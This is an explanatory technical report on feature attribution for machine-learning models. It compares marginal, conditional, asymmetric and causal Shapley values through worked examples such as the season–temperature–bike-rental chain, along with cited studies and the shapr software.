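# Upstream or downstream credit: asymmetric and causal Shapley values compared

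## How Shapley values assign credit, and what a causal graph adds

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of inputs, called features, and outputs a number, such as the probability that a borrower defaults or the price of a flat. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its share of that number. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts with linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. A simple way to score a feature in such a model is to multiply its coefficient by its value. This score implicitly compares the value with zero, which can be an arbitrary baseline. In the paper's example, the score for being male is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

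Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees have no coefficients that show how much each feature matters. The most popular scores for these models are Shapley values, which come from game theory and are named after Lloyd Shapley, who published the idea in 1953. They work well when the features are unrelated, but real features often affect one another. Age affects education, for example, and education affects occupation. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values are two attempts to include this causal knowledge in the scores, and they can divide credit for the same prediction quite differently.

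### An average over orderings

Chen and colleagues explain the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The amount one employee adds depends on who is already there. That employee's Shapley value is therefore the average increase in profit when they arrive, calculated over every order in which the staff could arrive.

In a prediction model, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition S is a set of features whose values count as known, and the value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Suppose a model predicts a flat's price, in thousands of euros, from its floor area and district. The average prediction over all flats is 200. For one flat, the expected prediction is 240 when only the area is known and 220 when only the district is known. With both known, the model predicts 300. The two features'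 scores must add up to 100, the difference between this prediction and the average. If the area comes first, it adds 40 and the district then adds 60. If the district comes first, it adds 20 and the area then adds 80. Averaging over the two orders gives a score of 60 for the area and 40 for the district.

With n features in a set N, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

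The bracket is the rise in expected output when i joins the coalition S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With two features, both fractions are one half, as in the flat example.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, restate for prediction models:

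- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which is the average prediction.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null player: a feature that changes the value of no coalition when it joins gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.

Efficiency holds in each ordering separately, because each step begins where the last one ended. The scores would therefore still add up to the same total if the orderings were weighted unequally or some were left out. Linearity and the null-player condition would also hold. Only symmetry requires equal weights, and Frye and colleagues give up that condition.

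### Filling in the missing features

In the flat example, we took 240 and 220 as given. In practice we have to compute them, and most models cannot run with the district missing. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are binary features, each equal to 1 in half of all cases, and they agree 90% of the time. The model copies X₂ and ignores X₁. In the case to be explained, both features equal 1, so the prediction is 1. The baseline is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between the two features.

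Marginal Shapley values draw the missing features from the data at large, without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where x_S stands for the known values and X with the barred S for the features outside the coalition. Knowing X₁ then leaves X₂ at even odds, so v({1}) is 0.5, the same as the baseline. X₁ adds nothing in either ordering. It scores 0 and X₂ scores 0.5.

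Conditional Shapley values draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Now X₁ = 1 makes X₂ = 1 likely, so v({1}) rises to 0.9. If X₁ comes first, it adds 0.4 and X₂ adds the last 0.1. If X₂ comes first, it adds the whole 0.5 and X₁ adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives X₁ 0.2 and X₂ 0.3.

A feature that the model never uses therefore receives two fifths of the credit. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through the version of this example in which the features always agree. They regard the result as a flaw because a non-zero score no longer implies that the function depends on the feature. The null-player condition still holds, because it applies to the value function, which X₁ does change. The analogous condition on the model itself fails, and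 that is probably the one most users have in mind.

Marginal Shapley values can depend on unrealistic inputs because they fill in missing features with randomly drawn values. In a census example from Frye and colleagues, a person who has never married is assigned the relationship "husband". A model's output for such a person may be close to meaningless, since the training data contained nothing similar. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), who describe the *shapr* software package for conditional values, count this among the reasons marginal values mislead when features depend heavily on one another.

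Conditional values avoid averaging over people who could not exist, but they are hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over the people who match may use only one or two rows. This difficulty has shaped how the field computes Shapley values. SHAP, the method that made them popular in machine learning, defines them conditionally, but Jullum and colleagues recount that the estimation method that came with it computes marginal values.

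The two kinds of score agree in general only when the features are independent. Otherwise, the better choice seems to depend on what the user wants to find out. Someone debugging a model wants to know which inputs it uses, which marginal values show. Someone who suspects that a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity wants to see that hidden dependence, and conditional values can reveal it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) take this view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and found that one value function did better in credit-risk modelling and the other in biological discovery.

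### Seeing a value and setting it

Neither calculation used any information about why X₁ and X₂ agree. X₁ may cause X₂, X₂ may cause X₁, or a third variable may cause both. The data look the same in each case, and so do the marginal and conditional scores.

Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs mainly in the dry season. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but the gardener who has just turned it on cannot infer either from seeing it run. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for the gardener's case, where someone sets X to x from outside. This cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves everything else working as before.

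The table applies this to the two features. It gives the probability that X₂ = 1, which is also the expected output of the model that copies X₂.

| How the features are related | After seeing X₁ = 1 | After setting X₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If X₁ is the cause, setting it to a value has the same effect on X₂ that one would expect from observing that value. In the other two rows, setting X₁ overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves X₂ unchanged. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a hidden common cause of this kind, with the features' roles swapped, to argue that conditional values can mislead when features correlate strongly.

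Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build the do-operator into the value function:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The known features are now set by intervention, and the missing ones change only if the known ones cause them. The Shapley formula does not change. Heskes and colleagues also allow for features that affect each other, such as obesity and sleep apnoea. In that case, intervening on either feature changes the distribution of the other just as observing it would.

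Janzing and colleagues also use the do-operator, but they arrive at marginal Shapley values because they intervene on the model's inputs rather than on the real-world features those inputs describe. Entering a higher age changes no other input, whereas growing older may change a person's income. If only the inputs matter, none of them causes another, and those that are not set keep their ordinary distribution. Many authors therefore call marginal Shapley values "interventional", which can be confusing. Heskes and colleagues chose the word "causal" for values that respect the causes in the world.

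### Graphs and effects

A directed acyclic graph shows which variables cause which others. Each variable is a node, with an arrow, or edge, from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its ancestors are all the variables from which arrows lead to it in one or more steps, and its descendants are all the variables it leads to in the same way. In the garden example, season is a parent of rain and sprinkler, which are both parents of wet pavement, so wet pavement is a descendant of all three. Upstream means nearer to the root causes, and downstream means nearer to the model's output, which one can add to the graph as a last node with an arrow from every input feature.

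If the graph leaves out no common cause, it splits the joint probability of all the variables into one factor per variable:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{j}P(x_j\mid \text{parents of }x_j).$$

Setting a variable removes its own factor and inserts the chosen value wherever the variable appears as a parent. Turning on the sprinkler removes the factor that links it to the season. The factors for season and rain stay the same, while the factor for the pavement now has the sprinkler's value fixed at "on". Setting a variable can therefore affect only its descendants.

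These methods rely on a causal graph. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the graph in the vast majority of applications, so they recommend marginal and conditional values for practical use. This objection is serious, but a full graph is not always necessary. Frye and colleagues use whatever parts of the causal order the user is confident of, such as that age precedes education. Heskes and colleagues also need a partial order, along with a judgement on whether features of equal rank share a hidden cause or influence one another.

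A causal graph lets us split a feature's influence by route. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ as in the first row of the table, and the model now adds the two features together. When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Setting X₁ to 1 without changing the distribution of X₂ raises the expected output to 1.5, so the direct effect of X₁ is 0.5. If X₂ is also allowed to change with X₁, its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This adds an indirect effect of 0.4, for a total effect of 0.9. Heskes and colleagues split every step of every ordering in this way, which gives each score a direct and an indirect part. Marginal values have no indirect part, because setting one feature leaves the distribution of the others unchanged.

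When features interact, the order in which direct and indirect effects are measured matters. Take a model that outputs 1 only if both features equal 1, and suppose X₁ rises from 0 to 1. The expected output rises from 0 to 0.9. The direct effect, with X₂ still behaving as it does when X₁ is 0, is only 0.1. The indirect effect, with X₁ held at 0 while X₂ behaves as if X₁ were 1, is 0, because the output is always 0 when X₁ is 0. The two effects therefore sum to 0.1, not to the total of 0.9. Pearl's theorem in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that the total effect equals the indirect effect of the change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which here is 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9. Heskes and colleagues get parts that always sum to the total because they measure the indirect part with the feature already at its new value.

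If X₁ causes X₂ in the earlier model that copies X₂, then X₁ has no direct effect on the output and X₂ has no indirect one. The prediction is 0.5 above the baseline. If X₁ comes first in the ordering, it is credited with 0.4 and X₂ with 0.1; if X₂ comes first, it is credited with all 0.5. The graph establishes that X₁ affects the output, but not which feature should be credited with the 0.4. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a closely related "indirect influence" debate over whether a feature that the function does not use should count as an input to it. Frye and colleagues suggest that where a cause fully determines its effect, one might want to give the cause all the importance. Asymmetric Shapley values usually keep only the orderings in which causes come first, while causal Shapley values in their standard form average over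 all orderings, so the two methods can disagree even when their users agree on the graph.

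## Season, temperature and bike rental: both methods on one causal chain

The season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many people rent a bike. Heskes and colleagues use this chain to compare their causal Shapley values with the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues. With only two input variables, we can work out every score by hand. We can also try both methods on real rental figures from Washington, D.C.

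### Which orderings, and how to fill the gaps

To calculate Shapley values, the user must choose which feature orderings to include and what to assume about the features still missing at each step.

Asymmetric Shapley values (ASV) change the first decision. Frye and colleagues define the score of feature i as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where π runs over all orderings and B stands for the set of features that come before i in the ordering π. The weights w(π) are never negative and sum to 1. If all n! orderings get the same weight, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value. To build in causal knowledge, Frye and colleagues give equal weight to every ordering in which each known cause comes before its effects, and no weight to the others. (They also describe the opposite rule, with effects first, which suits some questions about discrimination.)

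The more the user knows about the causal order, the fewer orderings ASV uses. Four features have 24 possible orderings. If the user knows only that one of them is a cause of the other three, 6 orderings remain. If the user knows that the four form a single chain, one remains. If the user knows nothing about the causal order, ASV uses all 24 and is the same as the symmetric version.

Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry condition, and Frye and colleagues defend this by looking at when the condition applies. With conditional values, it applies to two features if they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever else is known. Apart from features that have no bearing on the output, this usually happens because each feature determines the other's value. In that case, they would consider giving all the importance to the feature that is the cause.

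Causal Shapley values keep every ordering, with equal weight, and change the second decision by setting the known features instead of observing them. Heskes and colleagues point out that the two decisions are independent of each other. One can therefore combine them freely:

| How missing features respond to known ones | All orderings | Causes first |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Marginal | (rarely used) |
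| As they would if someone observed the known values | Conditional | ASV as Frye and colleagues define it |
| As they would if someone set the known values | Causal | Asymmetric causal |

The last two entries in the right-hand column usually give the same scores. Observing a feature and setting it give different results only when the effect is known and the cause is missing. This happens only in orderings that put temperature before season, which ASV excludes. Heskes and colleagues prove in their supplement that the two asymmetric versions agree in general, as long as no hidden common cause links features that the user has placed on the same level.

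### Dividing six units between season and temperature

Let X₁ be the season and X₂ the temperature, each measured from its yearly average so that both have mean zero. Given a season x₁, the expected temperature is αx₁. The model, f = βx₂, uses only the temperature. Its average output is zero, so the two scores must sum to βx₂.

The calculation needs the values of four coalitions. With neither feature known, v is 0. With the temperature known, v is βx₂ whether or not the season is also known, because the model uses only the temperature. The methods differ only in the value they give the coalition that contains just the season. With marginal values, the expected temperature stays at its yearly average, so v({1}) is 0. With conditional and causal values, it moves to αx₁, so v({1}) is αβx₁.

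If the season comes first, it gets v({1}) and the temperature gets the rest. If the temperature comes first, it gets the whole βx₂ and the season gets nothing. ASV uses only the season-first ordering, while the other methods average the two. With α = 0.5, β = 2, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, for example, the prediction is 6.

| Method | Season | Temperature | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | βx₂ | 0 and 6 |
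| Causal | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | 1 and 5 |
| Asymmetric | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | 2 and 4 |

Setting the season alone raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and setting the temperature alone raises it from 0 to 6. These effects sum to 8, but the prediction is 6. The season acts entirely through the temperature, so adding the two effects counts the season's 2 units twice. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 6, and the methods differ in where they subtract the extra 2 units: marginal values subtract both from the season, ASV subtracts both from the temperature, and causal values subtract one from each.

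A feature's causal Shapley value need not equal the total effect of setting that feature on its own. Here the season's total effect is 2, but its causal score is 1. Heskes and colleagues describe a causal Shapley value as an estimate of a feature's total effect, which is true of each step in the calculation but not necessarily of the average. The asymmetric score equals the total effect for the season but is smaller than the total effect for the temperature.

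In the example, ASV gives the temperature twice as much credit as the season, even though the season is the root cause. The temperature gets β(x₂ − αx₁), the part of its effect that the season did not predict. The day is 3 units warmer than average. The season accounts for 1 of those units, and the other 2 add 4 to the prediction. The temperature would get zero credit on every day only if the season determined it exactly, though on a single day it also gets zero if it happens to match the seasonal expectation. If the season did determine the temperature exactly, x₂ would be 1 and the prediction would be 2. ASV would then give the season 2 and the temperature 0, causal Shapley values would give each 1, and marginal Shapley values would give the season 0 and the temperature 2.

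Suppose two days in different seasons are equally warm, with the temperature 1 unit above the yearly average, but x₁ is 2 on the first day and −2 on the second. With α and β unchanged, the model predicts 2 for both days.

| Method | Warm season: season and temperature | Cold season: season and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Causal | 1 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| Asymmetric | 2 and 0 | −2 and 4 |

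The temperature is as expected on the first day and 2 units higher than expected on the second. Marginal Shapley values cannot reflect this difference, but causal Shapley values do, and asymmetric Shapley values (ASV) reflect it more strongly.

The causal values in the table so far equal the conditional values, because the two agree whenever the model ignores the season. They differ once the model also uses the season. The general formulas in the supplement to Heskes and colleagues' paper cover this case. Let the model be f = x₁ + 2x₂, and suppose that each unit of temperature also shifts our best guess of the season by half a unit. The prediction for the day in the first example is now 8. Conditional values give the season 2.25 and the temperature 5.75, while causal values give them 3 and 5. The difference of 0.75 comes from the ordering that starts with the temperature. A warm day is evidence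 of a warm season, and conditional values credit the temperature for that evidence even though temperature doesn't influence the season.

### Four graphs behind the same data

The arrow from X₁ to X₂ was an assumption. Heskes and colleagues consider three other structures that could produce the same joint distribution, and in each the model still uses only X₂.

In a fork, X₂ causes X₁. Their example is a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season, with the temperature as the feature it ignores. In the confounder case a hidden variable causes both features: X₁ might be obesity and X₂ sleep apnoea, with a genetic disposition behind the two, in a model that predicts hours of sleep. In a cycle, obesity and sleep apnoea each make the other worse. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by one of the co-authors, tabulates the results for all four structures.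 With the numbers used above, they are as follows, with the score of X₁ first:

| Method | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | Hidden common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Conditional | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| ASV | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Causal | 1 and 5 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 |
| Asymmetric causal | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 |

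The first two rows do not change because those methods do not use the graph. In the fork, ASV and causal values give the same result for different reasons. ASV puts X₂ first, and once X₂ is known, X₁ adds nothing. Causal values use both orderings, but setting X₁ does not change X₂, so X₁ gets zero in each.

With a hidden common cause, the two methods give different results. Neither feature is an ancestor of the other, so ASV keeps every ordering and gives the conditional result. It assigns 1 unit to obesity, although in this graph changing a person's obesity would alter neither their sleep apnoea nor the prediction. I think this is the clearest advantage of intervening over observing in the comparison. But it depends on the user knowing which of the last two columns applies, because their data are identical.

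### When the user knows only part of the graph

When the user has only a partial causal order, Heskes and colleagues turn it into a chain graph, which sorts the features into ordered groups called components. Arrows run from earlier components to later ones, and plain lines without arrowheads join the features inside a component. For each component with more than one feature, the user also states whether the remaining dependence comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The distribution of the missing features is then

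$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{\tau\ \text{confounded}}P\bigl(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid \mathrm{pa}(\tau)\bigr)\prod_{\tau\ \text{mutual}}P\bigl(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid \mathrm{pa}(\tau),\,x_{\tau\cap S}\bigr).$$

Here τ is a component and pa(τ) stands for the values of its parents, whether known or already filled in. The software works through the components in causal order and draws values for the missing features in each. When the features in a component influence each other, the draw depends on the known features in that component. In a confounded component the draw ignores them, because setting one feature breaks its link with the others. The software then runs the model on the completed inputs and averages the outputs over many draws.

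Two older methods, marginal and conditional Shapley values, are special cases of causal Shapley values. When all features sit in one component, causal values reduce to marginal values if the component is confounded and to conditional values if the features influence each other. Anyone who reads marginal values as a description of the world has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that no feature affects any other.

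A user who is unsure of the order can repeat the calculation with several different orders. Bucur mentions a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions in which Banerjee and colleagues considered three plausible partial graphs.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues ran their real-data test on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days and kept the rest for testing. The model has seven features: the number of days since January 2011 (the trend), a cosine and a sine that track the time of year, temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity.

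The paper's causal chain puts the trend first, the two seasonal variables second and the four weather variables third. It treats the seasonal pair as confounded. It treats the weather variables as influencing one another, because the paper has no good account of how they relate. Seven features have 5,040 orderings, of which this partial order leaves 48 for the asymmetric methods.

Across the test days, marginal values attribute the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal values give the season much more credit for the busy summers and quiet winters. The contrast is clearest on two days in late 2012, one in October at 13 degrees Celsius and the other on 3 December at 13.27 degrees. (The paper dates the first to 10 October, but the later replication and Bucur's slides use 9 October.) The model predicts 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day, against an average of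 about 4,540. Thirteen degrees is cool for early October and mild for December, so the pair resembles the two equally warm days in the worked example.

Marginal values give nearly the same explanation for both days, attributing almost everything to temperature. ASV puts most of the weight on the season. Causal values credit both features and still distinguish the two days. Heskes and colleagues consider this the most sensible of the three explanations.

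Their figure leaves out symmetric conditional values. Olsen repeated the comparison with all five variants in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a tutorial for the *shapr* package, and found that conditional values were extremely similar to causal ones. The balance between season and temperature therefore comes from averaging over all orderings, and the do-operator contributes very little to it here. This fits the algebra, in which the two methods differ only to the extent that the temperature is evidence about a season the model also uses directly. The bike data support including both orderings for a balanced explanation, but they are weak evidence for intervening rather than observing. The hidden-common-cause example is a much better argument for intervening.

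Looking at only one temperature variable also understates the role of temperature, because the model has two nearly identical ones that share the credit. When Olsen treated the pair as a single feature, its causal scores ranged from about −1,000 to 1,000 rentals, compared with about −500 to 500 for each variable separately.

Placing the trend first in the order raises a further difficulty. In Olsen's code, the two seasonal variables are the cosine and sine of a multiple of the day count, so the trend determines both exactly, as in the deterministic case. With the true conditional distribution, ASV would give all of the season's credit to the trend and none to the seasonal variables. They keep their large scores because the calculation approximates the features with a joint Gaussian distribution, which captures only linear relationships, and over two full years the cosine has almost no linear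 relationship with the day count. Heskes and colleagues presumably meant the trend to represent the growth of the rental scheme rather than the date. Even so, the finding that ASV favours the season depends partly on an approximation that does not capture the seasonal variables' exact dependence on the trend.

### What the software can do

The original package for causal values, CauSHAPley, works only with the Gaussian approximation. The *shapr* package has since taken over and extended its code. Jullum and colleagues list five variants in version 1.0.8: conditional and causal values, each either symmetric or asymmetric, and symmetric marginal values. Users choose a variant with three settings, which give the causal order, mark the confounded components and restrict the orderings. A Python version offers the same variants, though its developers regard it as less mature.

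ASV works with every estimation method in the package because it needs the same quantities as conditional values, but for fewer coalitions (20 out of 128 in the bike example). Causal values work only with the methods that draw samples of the missing features, because those samples can be drawn from the interventional distribution instead. The package's regression methods estimate the conditional average directly, without drawing samples, so they can't be adapted in this way.

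Heskes and colleagues expected causal values to be no more computationally complex than conditional ones. In practice they can take longer, because the software samples one component after another and often repeats the same step for different coalitions. With the features in six groups, Olsen's run took 4.8 seconds for conditional values, 15.4 seconds for causal values and 1.5 seconds for asymmetric causal values. These times are short, but the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, and some more flexible estimation methods are far slower than the Gaussian one.

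### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues want to explain the algorithm. The model in our chain does not use the season, so they would give the season a score of zero and reject the question of how to divide credit between season and temperature.

Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the program's inputs, which leads them to marginal values. This is practical because the only causal fact required is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of every program. Nobody has to decide whether obesity causes sleep apnoea. Janzing and colleagues also concluded that researchers who were trying to "improve" SHAP with better estimates of conditional expectations were replacing the right quantity with the wrong one.

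They backed this up with experiments on linear models. In the first set, they simulated three and then ten correlated Gaussian features, some with coefficients of zero. In the second, they used smartphone recordings of human activity, with 561 features and 10,299 rows. They picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. In each experiment, they took the correct score for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and compared marginal and conditional scores with it. Marginal scores did better and were especially precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

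These experiments cannot settle the dispute, because their benchmark, the coefficient times the distance from the mean, is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. In the bike chain, it gives 0 for the season and 6 for the temperature by definition, so someone who thinks the season deserves credit would not accept it. The results do show that conditional scores can differ a good deal from marginal ones on realistic data.

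Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values leave out indirect effects. A genetic marker that acts on a disease through several measurable symptoms would get no credit in a model that uses only the symptoms, however strong its influence. They want an explanation of the prediction to include how the features got their values.

The choice seems to depend on what the user wants to find out, as with conditional values. An engineer tracing a fault in the season field needs the marginal score, while a planner who wants to know why the model predicts a busy December day is asking partly about the time of year.

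Reporting the direct and indirect parts of each causal score answers the most obvious objection, because it shows readers that the season's score of 1 is entirely indirect and that the model makes no direct use of the season. But the direct parts do not match the marginal scores. The direct part for the temperature is 5 under causal values and 4 under ASV, because in some or all orderings, credit for the warmth that the season predicts already goes to the season. Someone who needs to know how strongly the model responds to its temperature input still has to calculate the marginal value, which is 6.

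### Do people explain things this way?

Heskes and colleagues support their preference with research on how people explain events. They start from norm theory, proposed in 1986 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, according to which people explain an outcome by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. In a Shapley calculation, the distribution of a missing feature serves as the normal alternative. Marginal values compare 13 degrees in December with the temperature on an average day of the year, whereas most people would probably compare it with an ordinary December day.

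This is a reasonable objection to marginal values, but it is not a reason to prefer causal values to ASV. If a December day should be compared with other December days, temperature should get credit for how far it departs from the December norm, which is the asymmetric score, β(x₂ − αx₁). Causal values average this score with one that treats the season as unknown and uses the whole year as the norm, as in the marginal calculation.

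Some of the other theories they cite favor symmetric values and others favor asymmetric ones. One, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, holds that people judge causation by considering a range of scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orderings. Work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman suggests that when events follow one another in time, people tend to give most of the credit or blame to the first cause, which is closer to ASV. Heskes and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on context and that asymmetric causal values may be better where there is a clear order in time. Season and temperature appear to be such a case, yet they call the symmetric result more natural there. They also prefer symmetric values because these react less to mistakes in the causal model. That reason doesn't depend on psychology and is probably the stronger one.

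Heskes and colleagues did not test any of these explanations on people, but they call for user studies to find out whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs. The wording of the questions in such a study would matter, because the same person could give different answers to "why were so many bikes rented?" and "why did the model predict so many?" The study would also need to measure more than whether people find an explanation natural. Heskes and colleagues warn that automated explanations can lead users to overestimate how well they understand a system, and an explanation that matches what someone already believes about the seasons could well increase that overconfidence.

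## A lengthening chain: how credit shrinks when variables are added

The chain from season to temperature had two features, but a user could describe the same weather with three or ten. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) argue in *Shapley Flow* that causal Shapley values wrongly reduce a feature's importance when the graph includes variables downstream of it.

Their example uses Pearl's garden again. A model takes four features: the season, whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. It outputs the probability that the pavement is slippery and, for simplicity, uses only the sprinkler and the pavement to calculate it. Marginal Shapley values give the season zero credit, although a different season would change the prediction. ASV gives the season all the credit, even though the prediction would also change if the sprinkler were switched off. Causal Shapley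 values credit the sprinkler and the pavement but give part of that credit to the season.

The complaint about ASV holds in full only if the season determines everything downstream of it. Otherwise, ASV credits the later features with whatever the season did not predict, as it did with the temperature. The complaint about causal Shapley values holds without that assumption, and we can calculate how much credit is lost.

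### A chain of identical copies

Wang and colleagues tested a chain of four variables, each an exact copy of the one before, with a model that uses only the fourth. They drew 1,000 samples and explained the second sample using the first as background. Marginal values gave no credit to the first three variables, and ASV gave none to the fourth. They did not compute causal Shapley values, but a short derivation (worked here) gives them for a chain of any length.

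Suppose there are n copies and the prediction is 1 unit above the baseline. Setting any copy to its value also sets every later copy, including the one the model uses, so every nonempty coalition is worth 1 and the empty coalition is worth 0. Whichever copy comes first in an ordering therefore adds the whole unit, and the rest add nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/n of the orderings, so each scores 1/n.

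| Method | First copy | Each copy in between | Last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| ASV | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the first copy changes the output by 1 however long the chain is, but its causal score falls from 1/2 in a chain of two to 1/4 in a chain of four and 1/10 in a chain of ten. The last copy, which is the only one the model reads, loses credit at the same rate.

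### Adding noise

Exact copies are an extreme case. In the chain considered here, each variable depends partly on the one before it and partly on chance, while the model still uses only the last. T_k is the total effect of setting feature k on its own.

The value of a coalition, measured from the baseline, is the total effect of its most downstream member, because setting that member cuts off everything before it. The root can therefore add something only if it comes first in the ordering. In every other ordering, a later feature is already set and blocks it. Its score is

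$$\phi_1=\frac{T_1}{n}.$$

The other scores follow from the same reasoning:

$$\phi_k=\frac{T_1}{n}+\frac{T_2-T_1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{T_k-T_{k-1}}{n-k+1}.$$

Causal Shapley values divide the root's effect equally among all n features. They divide whatever the second feature adds to that effect equally among the n − 1 features from the second onwards, and so on down the chain, until the last feature's addition goes to it alone. ASV considers only one ordering, so it gives each feature the difference between its own total effect and that of the feature before it. The linear case of the causal Shapley result also follows from the formula for a single ordering in the supplement by Heskes and colleagues, but this report's own argument does not need linearity.

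The day from the earlier example has a season of 2, a temperature of 3 and a prediction 6 units above the baseline. We now insert M, the strength of the sunlight, between season and temperature, with a value of 4 on this day. One unit of season raises the expected M by 1, and one unit of M raises the expected temperature by 0.5, so the season affects the temperature as much as before. The total effects are 2 for the season, 4 for the sunlight and 6 for the temperature.

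Adding the sunlight lowers the causal Shapley values from 1 to 0.67 for the season and from 5 to 3.67 for the temperature, and the sunlight gets 1.67. The day and the model are the same as before, and the model does not use M as an input. ASV stays at 2 for the season and falls from 4 to 2 for the temperature, with the other 2 going to the sunlight. Marginal values stay at 0 for the season and 6 for the temperature.

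*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a signal X reaches an outcome only through a noisy relay M. X and M both average 0.5, and both equal 1 in the case being explained, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide. Causal Shapley values give 0.25 to each. Urbaniak and colleagues object that the Shapley formula cannot account for the fact that X acts only through M.

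The tie depends on the example's numbers, because M takes exactly the value that X predicts. If M had been 1.4, it would have scored 0.65 and X would still have scored 0.25 (calculated for this report). Causal Shapley values separate the two variables when noise moves M away from its expected value, but they give a variable no extra credit for acting directly.

### When a score shrinks

In a linear system, we can say exactly when a root loses credit. Its influence reaches the output along one or more routes through the graph, and each route is open only if no variable on it is already set. If there are k listed variables between the root and the output, the root comes before all of them in 1/(k + 1) of the orderings. Its causal Shapley value is therefore

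$$\phi_{\text{root}}=\sum_{r}\frac{E_r}{1+k_r},$$

where E is the part of the total effect that travels along route r (worked here). The root keeps all of its direct effect, half of any effect that passes through one listed variable and a third of any that passes through two.

The share of its total effect that a root keeps therefore depends on how long the routes to the output are, not on how many descendants the root has. If a root affects the output through 200 parallel mediators, with one mediator on each route, it keeps half its total effect, the same as with a single mediator. The links don't have to be linear, as long as the model adds up a separate term for each mediator, because the linearity condition then lets us score each term as its own two-variable chain.

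Routes of different lengths can distort a score more seriously. In the garden, suppose a dry season raises the model's output by 6 points because the sprinkler is on, and by another 3 because the sprinkler wets the pavement. It also lowers the output by 12 points because the lack of rain leaves the pavement drier. The season's total effect is −3. If the user leaves rain off the list, the season's causal score is 6/2 + 3/3 − 12/2 = −2. Including rain changes the score to 6/2 + 3/3 − 12/3 = 0.

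A reader of the second explanation would conclude that the season made no difference. With a slightly larger direct sprinkler effect, the score would even be positive while the total effect was still negative. ASV gives the season −3 in both versions, because the season precedes everything else. (These figures are invented, and the calculation is worked here.)

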